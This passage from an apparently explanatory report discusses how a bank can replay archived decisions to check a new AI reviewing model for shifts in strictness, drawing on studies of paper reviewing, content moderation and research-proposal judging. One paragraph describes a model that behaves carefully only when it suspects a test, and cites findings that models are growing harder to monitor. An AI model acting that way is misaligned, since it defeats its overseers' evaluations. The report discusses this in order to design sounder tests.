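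|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 | 183 | 62% | 10% | 95 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 60 | 68% | 15% | 32 | 0 |

Ninety-five papers moved one way and none moved the other way, so no significance test is necessary. The two Opus versions are only seven months apart. Guo also told both versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted, which should have brought them closer together, but the gap was 79 points on the papers tested.

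Newer versions aren't always stricter. In Guo's study, Opus 4.8 accepted slightly more papers than Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's models were strict in every generation. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared how five pairs of successive model versions graded essays. Severity shifted in all five pairs, but not always in the same direction, even within one model family. The models ran on a hosted service, so the provider's software may have caused part of the shift. Some updates hardly matter. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found no reliable difference in accuracy between successive releases of MiniMax, a Chinese model family. Nobody can tell in advance how much an update will change a model's judgments, or in which direction, so the bank has to test each one.

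Switching to another company's model can have similar effects. Majumdar and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 the same full policy and the same 1,000 randomly chosen posts. Human reviewers considered 69% of the posts that GPT-5.6 flagged to be harmless, compared with 45% of those that Gemini 3.5 flagged.

Results are less clear for the kind of judgment safety reviewers often have to make. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77%, and guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

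Those two models may not really be worse than Fable 5. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by roughly 10 points in either direction, so even the 60% could be partly luck. The bank should keep every answer, because the answers to individual pairs would be much more informative than the totals. Suppose one model gets 55 pairs right and another gets 46. If the second model misses 12 pairs that the first got right, and gets 3 right that the first missed, McNemar's test gives *p* ≈ 0.04. If those counts are 27 and 18, the difference is still nine pairs, but *p* is about 0.23.

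For now, TASTE is a good reason not to let a model decide alone which of two safety plans is better. This holds even if a replay shows that two versions of the model are equally strict, since both could be guessing.

### What replay misses

None of the bank's 900 old cases involves an agent that hires other agents, so a new version could pass every replayed case and still handle such a request badly. The bank can add invented cases, labeled as invented, and new real ones every few months. It should keep a fixed core of perhaps 100 cases so it can still compare this year's results with last year's.

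The old cases may also be in a model's training data. Guo gave Opus 5.5 only the titles of 60 papers that the conference had already decided on. It recognized 28 and named a first author for 27 of them, all correctly. Recognition can affect decisions. Opus 4.6 said in its reviews that it recognized 11 decided papers, and it accepted all 11, though at its usual rates it would have accepted about five. The conference had rejected three of the 11. Opus 5.5 did not favor papers it said it recognized.

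A bank's private files are less likely than public papers to be in the model's training data, but the vendor may have trained on its customers' data, and some of the cases may have been in the news. The bank can ask the model about each case by title in a separate session and drop those it recognizes. This check isn't enough on its own, because Opus 4.6 also claimed to recognize papers that first appeared months after its release. Cases from after the model's training ended are safer.

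A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. A reviewing model that was careful only during tests would pass every obvious replay, and the bank might not catch it by watching it work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says those tests indicate that several of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening.

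The bank can make its replays less obvious by giving old cases current dates and mixing them with new requests, but somebody has to make sure that a replayed approval never launches a product. The bank can also compare replays with live work. If the model refuses 30% of replayed cases but only 15% of similar new ones, either the new requests are better or the model treats the two differently. People could decide a sample of both to find out which. Test results for the reviewed model should be compared with live work too. If Larkspur 2.2 makes no wrongful refunds in the shop's repeated tests but several a month with real customers, the shop should rely on the results with real customers.

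### Drift or improvement?

A replay can't show whether the old decisions or the new ones are better, because some of the old outcomes were wrong. Majumdar and colleagues had people check 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labeled as harmful, and the reviewers agreed with only 84% of the labels. The reviewers also checked 1,000 similar posts that Bluesky had left alone, and judged 35% of those harmful. A model that reproduced all of Bluesky's decisions would look stable in a replay but would repeat all of these mistakes. If 10% of the bank's old outcomes were wrong, a perfect reviewer would change about 20 of the 200.

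The bank therefore needs some cases with answers from outside the archive. If no incident or appeal has supplied an answer, the bank can ask experts who don't know the old or new outcome. Baig and colleagues found that researchers agreed about proposals only 53% of the time at first. Agreement rose to 68% when they discussed their disagreements in pairs, revised their scores and kept only the judgments they felt strongly about. Also dropping pairs of proposals with similar scores raised it to 77%. This is a sensible way to build an answer key, but it removes most of the close calls. The bank can therefore use the key to catch serious mistakes but not to fine-tune its standards.

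Human reviewers gave a 3 or a 4 in 31% of their ratings of Guo's main sample. Opus 4.6 accepted 82% of those papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. At least by the reviewers' standard, Opus 4.6 was far too lenient, and Opus 5.5 was closer but too strict. The conference's decisions are due on December 16, 2026, and Guo has registered plans to compare the models with them.

The next step is to find out whether the new version noticed more problems or judged the same problems more harshly. Guo separated the two by swapping written critiques between versions, with all scores removed. Both versions scored 79 papers, and acceptance was 35 points lower with critiques by Opus 5.5 than with critiques by Opus 4.6, averaged across the two scorers. After another model had rewritten the critiques in neutral language, a typical critique contained 27 weaknesses if Opus 5.5 wrote it and 12 if Opus 4.6 did. Guo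 then had GPT-6.1 Sol check each weakness against the paper for 30 of the papers, and it found support for 83% of the newer version's weaknesses and 87% of the older one's. So Opus 5.5 was finding many more real faults. But almost any paper has faults, and a longer list doesn't by itself make a paper unacceptable.

The bank can do the same with its 16 changed cases by having the new version list each product's risks, without a recommendation, and giving that list to the old version. If the old version then reaches the new decision, the new version probably identified something in the file that the old one had missed, and a person should check whether the finding is true. If the old version keeps its earlier decision, the two versions probably differ in how much risk they accept, and the board should decide how much is acceptable.

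Sometimes both decisions fit the policy. In the Bluesky study, one model often labeled a post "rude" and cited the definition of rudeness, while another called the same post safe and cited an exception. Two of the researchers reviewed these disagreements and agreed on the better decision in only 40% of them. The bank can spot such cases quickly by asking its reviewing model to name the clause behind each decision. It then needs to add a sentence to the policy, because more testing won't resolve them.

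A shift in strictness can be fairly easy to correct if the reviewer still ranks cases in a similar order. On 57 of Guo's papers, the rankings by the two Opus versions had a correlation of 0.73, although the shares they accepted differed by 44 percentage points. When Guo had each version accept its own top 30%, they agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 using their raw ratings. A quota like this can work for a conference but not for a bank, because all of a bank's requests this month might be dangerous, or none of them. The bank should instead set the new version's threshold using cases with known answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) points out that a new version may also rank cases differently or stop telling them apart, and no threshold can correct that.

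### What to do with the result

| Result of the replay | What the bank should do |
|---|---|
| No more changes than when the old version ran twice | Switch, and record how many cases it replayed and how large a shift it could have missed. |
| More approvals, and the answer key supports the old refusals | Keep the old version or have people check every approval. If the new version is already in use, reopen its approvals, starting with the most dangerous products. |
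| More refusals because of real risks that the old version missed | Switch, and look for the same risks in products that are already running. |
| More refusals for the same risks | Have the board choose how much risk to accept, then adjust the instructions or the threshold and replay again. |
| Many changes in both directions | Read the changed cases before switching, since no adjustment of strictness will fix them. |
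| Two reasonable readings of the policy | Choose one, amend the text and apply it to old and new cases alike. |

The 13 extra approvals in the bank's replay belong in the second row only if the answer key supports the old refusals. If the old version refused harmless tools, the bank should switch to the new version and invite those teams to apply again. The replay itself doesn't change the old decisions, which stand until someone with the authority to overrule them does so.
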